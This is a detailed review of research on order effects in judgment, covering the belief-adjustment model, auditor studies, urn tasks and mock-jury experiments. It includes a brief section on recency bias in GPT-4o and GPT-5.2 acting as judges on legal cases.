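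Shehata, Glogger and colleagues (2024), in *Same News Frames, Different Issues*, recruited 1,956 people from a probability sample in Sweden. The study's articles were about either antibiotic resistance or climate change, and framed the issue in terms of its consequences for either the economy or public health. Swedes knew much more about climate change, which had received far more news coverage. The researchers measured people's beliefs once before the articles and twice afterwards, and found that recency was the main influence on how beliefs changed over time. They were mainly interested in the economic frame and used the health frame mostly as a competitor to it, so the study is less direct evidence of an order effect than an experiment that reverses two messages and compares the final opinions.

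The political studies support Miller and Campbell's finding that the last speaker has an advantage when there is a gap between the messages. They offer much less support for the finding that people favour the first message when they receive both together and then wait before judging.

### A judge who reads everything in one sitting

Miller and Campbell found no order effect when the second case immediately followed the first and people judged right after it. Reading a debate transcript from start to finish and then picking a winner is closest to this timing.

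The forgetting theory also predicts very little effect over such a short time, as long as influence fades over days or weeks. A message that loses half its influence in a week loses only 0.07% in ten minutes and about 9% in a day. If people forget much faster, and half the influence is gone in an hour, the message loses 11% in ten minutes. That could matter in a close contest, but a judge with the transcript can reread an argument she has forgotten.

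Debates with several rounds reduce the gap further. If both sides restate their main points near the end, their latest statements may be only a minute or two apart, even if the debate began an hour earlier. Similarly, in a long trial, the defence may present its evidence days after the prosecution does, but the closing arguments go over both cases again. Mitchell points out that the defence's closing argument immediately follows the prosecution's.

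The results for longer delays matter when a judge spreads the work over several days. A judge who reads one side's case on Monday and the other's the following Monday, then decides at once, is in the same situation as the participants who favored the last speaker. If she reads both cases on a Friday and decides on Monday, the rates in the table imply an advantage of about one point for the first speaker. Only Miller and Campbell's experiment directly supports such a reversal, and it used a delay of a week, not three days.

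An AI judge that receives the whole transcript at once has no delay between the messages, so forgetting over time can't explain any preference it shows for the first or last speaker. Forgetting is also an unconvincing explanation for the recency effect in Engel and colleagues' theft case, because the case was short and jurors would have had to forget much of what they read first within minutes.

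## Does asking for a judgment after each piece of evidence create the effect?

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed how a recency effect can come from the way people combine new evidence with what they already believe, even if they forget nothing. In their belief-adjustment model, a person adjusts her current belief for each piece of evidence, then starts from the adjusted belief when she considers the next piece. Response mode matters in the model because someone who must give a rating after every piece has to work this way, while someone who gives one rating at the end can weigh everything together.

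### How the model produces recency

The model represents belief as a number between 0 and 1, and each piece of evidence has a strength between 0 and 1 with a plus or minus sign:

new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

The weight is the old belief for negative evidence and one minus the old belief for positive evidence. The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for how sensitive the person is to that kind of evidence. The examples here set both constants to 1.

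Suppose a juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.5, and the prosecution's evidence has a strength of +0.4 and the defence's −0.4. If the prosecution goes first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.70, and the defence's evidence then lowers it by 0.70 × 0.4 to 0.42. If the defence goes first, her belief falls by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.30, then rises by 0.70 × 0.4 to 0.58. Her final belief in guilt is therefore 0.16 higher when the prosecution goes last. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence for each side would cancel, and she would end at 0.5 in both orders.

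The last speaker has an advantage because the first has moved the juror away from the last speaker's position, leaving more room to move her back. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, attribute this contrast effect to surprise. People give more weight to evidence that conflicts with their current beliefs because it stands out.

The size of the gap follows from the formula. Call the starting belief b, the strength of the positive evidence p and the strength of the negative evidence n. The final beliefs are:

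- positive then negative: (1 − n) × (b + (1 − b)p)
- negative then positive: b(1 − n) + (1 − b(1 − n))p

Subtracting the first from the second leaves p × n. With two pieces of strength 0.4, that is 0.4 squared, or 0.16.

The starting belief doesn't affect the size of the gap. A juror who begins at 0.9 ends at 0.56 or 0.72, depending on the order, which is the same gap of 0.16. A fixed advantage in log-odds, by contrast, moves a probability less when the case is one-sided. The gap also grows quickly with the strength of the evidence. Two cases of strength 0.1 produce a gap of only 0.01, but two of strength 0.6 produce a gap of 0.36. So if the model is right, order should matter most when both sides have strong evidence.

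Splitting a side's case into smaller pieces makes no difference by itself. Two pieces of +0.225 raise a belief by almost exactly as much as one piece of +0.4, so the juror ends up with the same belief and the other side's evidence then has the same effect.

The model also predicts that order won't matter when all the evidence points the same way. A juror who starts at 0.5 and hears a strong piece of evidence (+0.4) and a weak one (+0.1) ends at 0.73 in either order. A simpler theory, in which people always give extra weight to whatever came last, predicts instead that the juror will end higher when the strong piece comes second.

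### One rating at the end

A person who waits until the end can add up the evidence first and adjust her belief once. In the example, +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, so she stays at 0.5 whatever the order. Hogarth and Einhorn thought people often take the first item as their starting point and then adjust too little for the rest, which would produce primacy.

But nobody can see whether a person really waits. Combining many complicated items at once is hard work, and it is easier to keep a running opinion and update it. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore predicted that people would process complex evidence piece by piece even when the experimenter asks for only one rating. They also expected people to react less and less to new evidence in a long series, which favours the items at the start. Their predictions for mixed evidence are:

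| Response mode | Short series, simple items | Short series, complex items | Long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Recency | Recency | Shift towards primacy |
| End-of-sequence | Primacy | Recency | Shift towards primacy |

A short series has between 2 and 12 items and a long one has 17 or more.

The model's predictions for step-by-step judgment are clear and testable, but its predictions for end-of-sequence judgment depend on complexity, which has no agreed definition. According to Koch and colleagues, Hogarth and Einhorn placed a study with items of about 23 words between simple and difficult. Kennedy (1993) used eight items averaging 13 words and classed the task as simple for auditors but complex for business students, because the auditors were familiar with that kind of task. If researchers decide how complex a task was after seeing the results, the model can fit either primacy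 or recency.

Opposing speeches in a trial or debate are much longer than 23 words, and a typical judge is new to the case. The model therefore predicts recency for most such judges, even if they give only a final verdict.

### Tests with auditors

Much of the research on the model has used auditors, who collect favourable and unfavourable evidence about a company over weeks and revise their opinion as they go. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors in total. Order had no significant effect in the experiment that used only positive evidence or in the one that used only negative evidence, as the model predicts.

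The other two used two or four pieces of mixed evidence and compared giving a rating after each piece with giving one at the end. In one, order mattered only when auditors gave a rating after each piece. In the other, it mattered in both conditions.

The two null results with one-sided evidence favour the contrast explanation over the theory that the latest item always counts more, but the samples were small. If the experiments were about the same size, each had roughly 63 auditors, or about 31 per order. If the standard deviation was 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between the two orders would be about 10 points either way. In a mixed-evidence experiment that also split the auditors by response mode, the margin within each mode would be about 14 points. Finding no order effect in one end-of-sequence condition is therefore only weak evidence that there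 was none.

Koch and colleagues give a better estimate for step-by-step judgment. They asked 161 auditors, with an average of 10.9 years' experience, how likely it was that a financially troubled company would stay in business for another year. The auditors made an initial estimate from the company's accounts, then read two positive and two negative pieces of evidence, in one order or the other, and revised their estimate after each piece.

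| Evidence read last | Initial estimate | Final estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 55.0% | 63.4% | +8.4 points |
| Negative | 52.7% | 48.7% | −4.0 points |

The changes differ by 12.4 points. The final estimates differ by 14.7 points (a Cohen's d of about 0.74), which includes a small difference present at the start. The participants assess evidence for a living, and when asked afterwards, they almost always agreed with the researchers about which way each piece pointed, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the result.

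In a second experiment, 92 auditors gave one estimate before the new evidence and another after reading all of it. They again showed recency. This is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on asking for an estimate after each piece, at least for complex material. But this experiment used eight pieces of evidence averaging 72.5 words, while the first used four averaging 47.5 words, so comparing them can't show how much it matters when auditors are asked for estimates.

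Koch and colleagues mainly studied whether sceptical auditors are less affected by order. In the step-by-step experiment, overall scepticism did not reliably predict a smaller effect (p = 0.185), but auditors who scored higher on the parts of the scale about examining evidence, such as suspending judgment and looking for more information, showed less recency. In the end-of-sequence experiment, more sceptical auditors put in more effort, which reduced recency. Tetlock's work on responsibility led to a similar conclusion about effort. The result is also compatible with Haugtvedt and Wegener's theory that careful thought favours the side heard first, since a push towards primacy would reduce recency.

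### Evidence of known strength

Nobody knows exactly how much an auditor should revise her opinion after reading that a bank has extended a loan. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by using abstract tasks. In a typical one, an experimenter draws coloured balls from one of two urns, and participants know how many balls of each colour are in each urn. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability, after every draw, that the balls are coming from a particular urn.

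Benjamin reviewed this research in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019). It documents underreaction to evidence, overreaction and confirmation bias, but only some of these errors produce order effects. A simple equation shows why:

new log-odds = d × old log-odds + c × evidence

A perfect reasoner has c = 1 and d = 1. Someone with c = 0.6 and d = 1 reacts too weakly to every piece of evidence, but opposite pieces still cancel in either order, so there is no order effect. If d is below 1, each update also shrinks the person's previous belief, so earlier evidence loses influence. With d = 0.8, c = 1 and evidence of +1 and −1, the log-odds end at −0.2 (a probability of 45%) when the positive evidence comes first and at +0.2 (55%) when it comes last, a recency gap of 10 percentage points.

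Confirmation bias has the opposite effect. If a person discounts evidence against her current belief by 20%, the first piece moves her to +1 and the second moves her back only to +0.2, so the side heard first gains the same 10 points. Studies that report only average underreaction or overreaction can't show which of these patterns to expect.

#### Details that point neither way

Real cases contain many details that don't help either side. These should leave beliefs unchanged, but Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Yourself* that such details often shift beliefs. Participants had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They received one clue at a time, with known probabilities, and stated their belief after each one. Some clues named a suspect, while others described the investigation and were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty.

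A second group read the same story, but in place of each neutral clue they received a message saying there was no new information. A third group did an equivalent task with urns, in which white balls were neutral.

| After a neutral signal | Story with neutral clues | Urns | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their stated belief | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
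| Average size of change, counting no change as zero | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| People whose pattern of answers fitted "resetting" | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Resetting means going back to exactly 0.5, as if the earlier evidence no longer counted. It happened even when a participant had strongly favoured one suspect.

The group that received "no information" messages helps isolate the effect of repeated questions. People in this group changed their answer about three times in five just because they were asked again, but the changes were small and almost never resets. The larger changes came from the neutral clues.

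Resets would create an order effect if an irrelevant detail came between the two sides' cases, though Albertazzi and colleagues did not compare two orders of the same evidence. Suppose each case shifts a juror's log-odds of guilt by 1. A juror who resets goes from 50% to 73% after the prosecution's case, returns to 50% after the irrelevant detail, and drops to 27% after the defence's case. In the other order she ends at 73%. The gap is 46 points for her and zero for a juror who ignores the detail, so if a quarter of jurors reset, the average gap is about 12 points. If the irrelevant detail comes after both cases, a reset returns the juror to 50% in either order, which removes the gap.

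It is uncertain how general this behaviour is. In a 1977 urn experiment, Troutman and Shanteau found that neutral samples moved people's judgments towards 0.5. LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people who revised their beliefs step by step mostly ignored neutral evidence.

#### Learning what causes what

Experiments on causal learning compare the two response modes more directly. When early cases suggest that a treatment helps and later cases suggest that it harms, people who give repeated ratings tend to show recency, according to *Learning about causal relations that change over time*. Those who give a single rating at the end tend to average the early and later cases or show primacy.

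This fits the predictions for simple items in a short series. But someone who has to rate the same treatment every few minutes might reasonably think the experimenter wants to know how well it is working now. Her final rating would then favour recent cases because of how she understood the question, even if she remembered and weighed all the evidence correctly. This misunderstanding is less likely in a criminal case, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't change as the evidence comes in.

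### Tests with criminal cases

Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), in *Judicial Decision Making*, had people assess a suspect's guilt and varied both the order of the evidence and the timing of the ratings. Ratings given after each piece of evidence showed a recency effect, while ratings given only at the end showed no order effect.

Qiao and Lagnado found the same pattern with four pieces of evidence on each side. Among the 81 people who rated guilt after every piece, the average final rating was 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence's came last. The two orders did not differ reliably among the 78 people who rated guilt only after all the evidence, or among the 93 who used a mixed response format.

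The belief-adjustment model can reproduce the step-by-step averages. If people start at 0.5, and the prosecution's four pieces have a combined strength of 0.52 and the defence's 0.37, they end at 0.67 when the prosecution goes last and 0.48 when the defence does. This is a weak test of the model, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any two averages.

#### What the null result can rule out

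Suppose individual ratings in the end-of-sequence group had a standard deviation of 0.25, somewhat more than among Koch and colleagues' auditors. With 39 people in each order, the margin of error on the gap between the two orders would be about 0.11. If the estimated gap was close to zero, a true gap as large as 0.19 is unlikely, but one of 0.10 can't be ruled out. An experiment of this size would detect a true gap of 0.10 only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 200 people in total.

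The evidence that response mode itself caused the difference is weaker still. Even if the end-of-sequence gap was zero, the difference between the two modes would be 0.19, with a margin of error of about 0.16. If the gap was 0.05, the difference would fall to 0.14 and no longer be statistically significant. The agreement with Kerstholt and Jackson makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

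The end-of-sequence group also gave a rating halfway, after reading the first side's evidence, so its members gave two ratings each, compared with eight in the step-by-step group. No group gave only one rating, so the experiment compared rating after every piece of evidence with rating after every side.

The belief-adjustment model's prediction for the group that gave two ratings depends on how people combine the four pieces of evidence on each side. If they add up the strengths of the pieces, each block is as strong as before and the gap should still be 0.19. If they average them, the strength is about 0.17 for the prosecution and 0.11 for the defence, and the gap should be only 0.02. The observed result fits averaging better, but the experiment didn't measure how people combined the pieces.

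### The effect of one extra rating

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested the halfway rating itself. They recruited 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal background. The participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 in the same six two-part cases that Bessis and colleagues later used. For some cases the participants gave a single rating at the end. For others they also gave one after the first part. Bessis and colleagues report the averages for the 715 final ratings:

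| Rating procedure | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Recency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating at the end | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| A rating halfway and one at the end | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Asking for a rating halfway through roughly doubled the gap in final ratings between the two orders, from 9% to 20% of the nine-point range (Cohen's d rose from about 0.29 to 0.59). The halfway rating lowered final ratings when the exonerating part came last and raised them when the incriminating part did, so it strengthened the influence of whichever part came second. The interaction between order and rating procedure was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

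White and colleagues had found something similar in earlier experiments, in which people saw a negative made-up advertisement and then a positive one. Those who rated the negative advertisement before seeing the positive one liked the positive one more than those who rated only the positive one did. Putting an impression into words or numbers may make it more definite, which would sharpen the contrast with the next item.

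Some psychologists use quantum probability, in which measuring a state can change it, to model how asking for a judgment might affect later ones. In these models, a juror's opinion is a mixture of possible answers until the juror states a rating, which settles it on one of them. Later evidence then acts on that settled opinion. Because operations of this kind can give different results in different orders, the models can also produce order effects. A simpler possibility is that any task between the two parts of the evidence, even one that didn't involve judging guilt, would make the second part stand out.

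About half of the gap, 0.84, remained when people gave only one rating. The margin of error is about 0.6 if the ratings are treated as independent, so the remaining gap is probably above zero. The true margin may differ because each person rated about six cases. Asking for an intermediate judgment therefore made the order effect larger but did not create all of it. Koch and colleagues also found recency among auditors who rated only at the end, and in Engel and colleagues' theft case a provisional leaning made little difference.

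Qiao and Lagnado's null result is harder to reconcile with these figures. Their end-of-sequence group gave a rating after each side, the same procedure that produced the larger gap in Poland. With 78 people, they should usually have detected a gap of 20% of the scale, though they could easily have missed a gap of 9%, like the one for single ratings. The studies also differed in their cases, participants and number of pieces of evidence in each block, and any of these could explain the different results.

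The legal professionals were also susceptible to the effect, despite their experience. The study included 120 people across four roles, too few to estimate precisely how the size of the effect differed between roles such as judge and prosecutor.

#### The same cases with AI judges

A debate protocol that records the judge's confidence after every speech makes the judging step-by-step. Bessis and colleagues tested whether such intermediate ratings also affect AI models by giving the Polish cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. Each model gave 720 final ratings under instructions close to those for the human participants.

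| Judge | Recency gap with one rating | Recency gap with a rating halfway as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The gap was larger with the halfway rating for all three models. The analysis for each model found that the halfway rating increased the order effect even after accounting for differences between the cases. This adjustment matters because the six cases differ greatly in strength, so chance differences in which cases fell into each group could affect a small gap such as GPT-5.2's.

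Instructions to be careful had inconsistent results. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but the same instruction made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. Koch and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces recency in people, so a remedy that works on human judges may have the opposite effect on a model.

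The halfway rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating in both orders, which it didn't do for people. The increase was 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias. Presenting every case in both orders and averaging the ratings would cancel the order effect, but GPT-4o's average would still be about one point higher than without the halfway rating.

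## How large are order effects in mock-jury experiments?

Most mock-jury experiments since 1968 have found recency effects, not the primacy effects that Lawson confidently predicted that year in a passage quoted by Temple Law School. In the two experiments with the fullest figures, changing the order moved average ratings of guilt by 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. One of them also found that the conviction rate shifted by about 25 percentage points, while the other found no reliable change in verdicts.

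### Reversing the sides, or moving the strong evidence

Stone's 1969 experiment supports Lawson's prediction. Mock jurors read one side of a criminal case and marked a tentative verdict, then read the other side and marked another. They then heard a forceful closing speech for the prosecution, whichever side they had read first. In their review of the early legal experiments, Engel and colleagues call the result a clear primacy effect.

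This doesn't fit well with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency when people judge after each side. The closing speech doesn't explain the discrepancy, because in the model a final speech of strength 0.2 shrinks the gap between the two orders by a fifth but can't reverse it. Perhaps people are more reluctant to take back a verdict than to adjust a rating, although the jurors in the theft case also chose a provisional verdict and still showed recency.

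Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, three years after Stone, varied which side presented first and whether each side's evidence ran from weak to strong or strong to weak. They found significant recency in three of the four conditions.

Thibaut and Walker also reported a recency effect in a simpler experiment. People heard 50 short factual statements about a case, 25 suggesting that an act was lawful and 25 that it was unlawful, and the researchers varied which 25 came first. The side presented last had more influence, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the pair's book *Procedural Justice*. This result fits poorly with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts a shift towards primacy in any series of 17 or more items. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that results from college students carry over to courts and asked for replications with more representative participants.

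Two later experiments also found recency effects, as Thibaut and Walker had. In 1986 Furnham replicated a recency effect that Anderson had found in 1959, when people made successive judgments on prosecution and defence evidence. In 2005 Costabile and Klein, who mainly measured convictions, found that incriminating evidence influenced mock jurors most when it came late in the trial.

Pennington thought the earlier experiments were too unlike a trial to support a general claim of recency. The 1982 mock trial therefore kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied only the order of the witnesses and the order of the testimony each one gave. Jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt testified first and began with their strongest testimony.

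Nearly 40 years later, *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reported a series of experiments that found recency instead. Participants read a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and they convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it was weak. In two of the experiments the fingerprint evidence was strong and the DNA evidence weak, and in another the researchers swapped them, so the result doesn't depend on jurors trusting one kind of evidence more. A further experiment, designed to detect primacy, used a different trial with six pieces of evidence and again found only recency.

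Pennington and the 2021 series both varied the order of strong and weak evidence, not the order of the prosecution and defence cases. Their results are therefore more relevant to how a prosecutor should arrange her witnesses than to which side should speak last. If the weak items in the 2021 series also pointed towards guilt, those experiments are further evidence against the belief-adjustment model, in which order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way.

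Order may affect opening statements differently from evidence. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene found in 1985 that the defence was more likely to win an acquittal if it made its opening statement early, especially if it spoke before the prosecution's opening. An opening statement gives jurors a way to interpret evidence they haven't heard yet. If the defence waits until the prosecution's witnesses have finished, jurors hear all of them with only the prosecution's interpretation in mind. So an early opening may help because it comes before the evidence, whether or not it comes before the other side's opening.

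Order sometimes makes no detectable difference. In *Combined Anchoring*, a preregistered experiment, 475 German law students received one recommendation from the prosecution and one from the defence. Such recommendations can act as anchors, pulling later judgments towards them. Both recommendations influenced the students, but the order did not. A recommendation is much simpler than a body of evidence, and people can easily keep two in mind and settle somewhere in between.

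### The theft case

Engel and colleagues' two studies allow a closer look at how an order effect develops. The accused man, Hans, was one of eight people who could open the safe. Its clock recorded the last opening at 19:14. A technician was at least 99% certain that he saw Hans hurry out of the accounts office about a minute later. But a manager saw Hans at a school at 20:00, in different clothes, and the drive there takes 45 to 50 minutes. Each item of evidence came with a sentence of argument from the prosecution or the defence. Participants saw each item once and couldn't go back.

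Glöckner and Engel had earlier estimated the probability of guilt, given all this evidence, at above 99.9%. Jurors' average ratings in the two studies ranged from about 52% to 69%, so they underestimated the probability of guilt by much more than the order changed their ratings. In this case, the order that produced the most convictions also produced the most accurate verdicts.

In the first study, jurors who read the incriminating evidence first rated guilt about 10 points lower than those who read the two sides in alternation, but the eight-point difference in convictions could have been due to chance. Engel and colleagues also fitted a model in which order affects rated guilt and rated guilt affects the verdict, and found a significant effect of order on verdicts through the ratings (p = 0.028). This makes it more plausible that order influenced some verdicts, but the total effect on convictions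 is what matters to a defendant, and the eight-point estimate of it is no more precise than before.

The second study repeated this comparison and added the full reversal. Jurors who read the incriminating evidence first convicted about 12 points less often than those who read alternating evidence. The average difference across the two studies was about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 9. The full reversal produced a shift of about 26 points across all its participants, with a margin of error of about 13. That result is compatible with a true shift of either 15 or 35 points.

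About half of the jurors in the second study gave a provisional verdict halfway through. The model's estimates for them are:

| Order of evidence | Provisional verdicts of guilty | Final rating of guilt | Final convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exculpating last | 60.5% | 53.3% | 33% |
| Alternating | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45% |
| Exculpating first, incriminating last | 11.9% | 64.1% | 58% |

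The order that produced the most provisional guilty verdicts produced the fewest final ones. Engel and colleagues conclude that jurors correct for the bias in their provisional verdicts. But much of this shift is to be expected, because anyone who has read only the incriminating evidence should become less sure of guilt after reading the exculpatory evidence. Perfectly consistent jurors would also start far apart, but they would finish at the same conviction rate. The jurors in this experiment finished 25 percentage points apart, in the opposite direction from their provisional verdicts.

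In the model, the overshoot in the ratings was a net advantage of about 11 points for the side heard last. Jurors who leaned towards guilt halfway through gave final guilt ratings about 24 points higher than those who leaned towards innocence, and leaning towards guilt was 49 percentage points more common when the incriminating evidence came first. Multiplying these two figures gives a pull of about 12 points towards the side heard first. But among jurors with the same provisional verdict, those who read the incriminating evidence last rated guilt 22.5 points higher. Subtracting the 12 points from this gives the net advantage.

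The provisional verdict's 12-point effect on the final verdict may be an overestimate. Some people believe accusations more readily than others, and they would tend to favour guilt both times even if their provisional verdict had no influence on the final one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students' tentative verdicts affected their final verdicts as jurors. If that finding rests on a simple correlation between the two, it has the same weakness. A better test is to ask only some jurors, chosen at random, for a provisional verdict.

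In Engel and colleagues' version of this test, order shifted rated guilt by 15 points without a provisional verdict and by 11 points with one. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so asking for a verdict is unlikely to have doubled the shift, but the study was too imprecise to detect a change of half in either direction.

Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) published both studies in a journal as *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments*. In the preprint, they caution against overinterpreting the results because not every comparison was significant in both studies.

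### A murder case that changed ratings but not convictions

Maegherman and colleagues expected primacy and registered that prediction in advance. Law students read that someone had shot a taxi driver in his car and that the police had arrested a man with a history of violence. The students then received four pieces of evidence: an eyewitness's response to a line-up, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and CCTV footage. Each had an incriminating and an exonerating version, and in pretests people rated the pieces as about equally strong.

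The students rated the likelihood of guilt and gave a verdict after the description of the case, again after two pieces of evidence, and again after all four. Four of the six groups received two incriminating and two exonerating pieces, with about 70 students in each group.

| Order of evidence | Rating before evidence | After two pieces | After four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exonerating, then two incriminating | 48.0 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
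| Two incriminating, then two exonerating | 46.4 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Alternating, ending with incriminating | 47.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Alternating, ending with exonerating | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 |

Reversing the two blocks moved the final rating by 10.2 points (Cohen's d of 0.42). The alternating sequences differed by 11.8 points, so mixing the evidence didn't remove the advantage of coming last. The average of these two differences, 11 points with a margin of error of about 5.6, estimates the recency effect more precisely than either comparison alone.

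Final conviction rates did not differ significantly between the four orders (p = 0.46). Maegherman and colleagues suggest that recency may therefore have limited practical consequences, but the sample was too small to be confident of this. If ratings followed a bell curve and students convicted when their rating was above 80%, the two block orders would give conviction rates of about 11% and 6%. With a threshold of 60%, the rates would be about 37% and 24%. A comparison of two groups of 70 would usually miss either difference.

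The students didn't seem to know that the last evidence had influenced them more. The order of the evidence made no significant difference to how important they said each piece had been to their decision. Across all orders combined, they rated the exonerating evidence as more important on average, 59.8 against 53.2. People's own accounts of what persuaded them are therefore a poor check for an order effect.

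### The sizes side by side

Engel and colleagues' review gives only the direction of the older results. Dashes in the table mark missing details. "Rated guilt" and "convictions" show the shift between the two orders, except in the first theft study, which compared one order with alternating evidence and so measured only part of the effect of a full reversal.

| Experiment and sample | What changed position | When people judged | Direction | Rated guilt | Convictions |
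|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 1969, mock jurors | The two sides' cases | Tentative verdict after each side | Primacy | – | – |
| Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, 1972 | The two sides' evidence | – | Recency in three of four conditions | – | – |
| Pennington, simulated jurors | Strong and weak witnesses | – | Primacy | – | – |
| Furnham, 1986 | The two sides' evidence | Step-by-step | Recency | – | – |
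| Costabile and Klein, 2005, mock jurors | Incriminating evidence | – | Recency | – | – |
| *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* | Strong and weak evidence | – | Recency | – | – |
| Engel and colleagues, first study, 221 people | Incriminating block first, or alternating | At the end, half also midway | Recency | 10 points | 8 points, not significant |
| Engel and colleagues, second study, 332 people | The two sides' evidence | At the end only | Recency | 15 points | 27 points |
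| Engel and colleagues, second study, 332 people | The two sides' evidence | Midway and at the end | Recency | 11 points | 25 points |
| Maegherman and colleagues, 407 law students | The two sides' evidence, in blocks | Three times | Recency | 10 points | No significant shift |
| Maegherman and colleagues, 407 law students | The two sides' evidence, alternating | Three times | Recency | 12 points | No significant shift |

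The shifts in rated guilt are similar across two crimes, two countries and several response modes, although Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group showed a larger shift, of 19 points. The shifts in convictions vary much more, probably partly because the theft case was almost evenly balanced, so many jurors were near their threshold for convicting.

Jurors' personalities may also affect the size of order effects. In a 1990 experiment, Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation of it either before or after. Explanations that came before had more influence on people high in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking), and explanations that came after had more influence on people low in it. In Saad's experiment, 224 participants judged a stabbing case. Those low in need for cognition were more prone to an order effect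 in their ratings of culpability, while those high in it relied on the strength of the arguments. Order influenced people low in need for cognition in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it influences people high in it.

Saad also varied the strength of each side's arguments. The strength of the prosecution's arguments significantly affected verdicts, but the order effect appeared only in the ratings.

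### Why would the last evidence count for more?

#### Memory

Costabile and Klein suggested that jurors put off an overall evaluation until someone asks for a decision, and then rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, which is usually what they heard last. Maegherman and colleagues think this could explain why order didn't affect convictions in their experiment. Their students had evaluated the whole case three times, so they would have depended less on recall at the end. But the same students' final ratings, given at the same time as their verdicts, did show a recency effect.

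Experiments on response mode are a bigger problem for the memory explanation. If memory caused recency, step-by-step judgment should weaken it, because people would evaluate the early evidence while it was still fresh. But Kerstholt and Jackson found that step-by-step judgment always produced recency, while a single judgment at the end produced it only among people who had received background information about the case. Memory may still contribute to recency in long trials.

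#### Coherence

Coherence-based reasoning is the theory that people decide by building an interpretation in which the evidence fits together. As the facts lead them towards a conclusion, that conclusion also changes how they see the facts. A juror who begins to believe that Hans is guilty may find the technician more reliable and start to doubt the travel time. This makes guilt seem more likely, which makes the technician seem more reliable still, until little conflict remains in the evidence. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) call this revaluation of the evidence a coherence shift and note that it disappears after some time.

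To measure coherence shifts, Engel and colleagues first asked participants about unrelated everyday situations that rested on the same inferences. In one, a woman was at least 99% certain that she recognised the man who had left flowers on a colleague's desk, and participants rated how likely it was, given her certainty, that he had left them. After the verdict, they rated the equivalent evidence in the theft case. Ratings moved towards the verdict by 0.42 points in the first study and 0.57 in the second, on a scale from −5 to 5.

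Coherence may seem to predict primacy, because an early interpretation should influence how people read later evidence. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found such an influence in 2001. They gave 126 students a civil case and 122 a criminal one, and asked them to record which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured so far. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, the students' leanings biased how they read new evidence, even though they had watched a 20-minute jurors' video warning against hasty conclusions. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports the same bias among prospective jurors.

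Engel and colleagues point out that coherence could also produce recency, if late evidence gets more attention and so has more influence on the interpretation jurors settle on. Because coherence could produce either primacy or recency, the direction of the effect can't test the theory. But if coherence shifts caused the order effect, their size should probably depend on the order. In both studies, jurors reinterpreted the evidence to fit their verdicts by about the same amount in every order, which suggests that something else determined which verdict they reached.

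A related theory emphasises how easily jurors can follow each side's story. Nancy Pennington (who did not write the 1982 study) and Reid Hastie presented evidence either in the order of events or in the order witnesses testified. A majority convicted when the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and a majority acquitted when the defence's was. So rearranging evidence can change a verdict by making one side's story easier to follow, even if being first or last has no effect. An alternating sequence may interrupt both stories, so it is an imperfect neutral baseline for measuring order effects.

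#### The strength of the last item

Another possibility is that jurors give extra weight to the last piece of evidence. The 2021 series supports this most directly, since a strong final item raised convictions. This explanation also fits the murder case, where sequences that ended with the same kind of evidence led to similar final judgments, whether the evidence came in blocks or alternated.

The theft case shows that the last item can't be the whole explanation. In the first study, the last item that favoured either side was the same exculpating one in both sequences, but ratings of guilt still differed by about 10 points. The rest of the evidence was in a different order. Hans's alibi, for example, came second in the alternating sequence and after all the incriminating evidence in the other. Jurors may have given extra weight to everything in the second half, or to a strong item that contradicted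 what they had come to believe.

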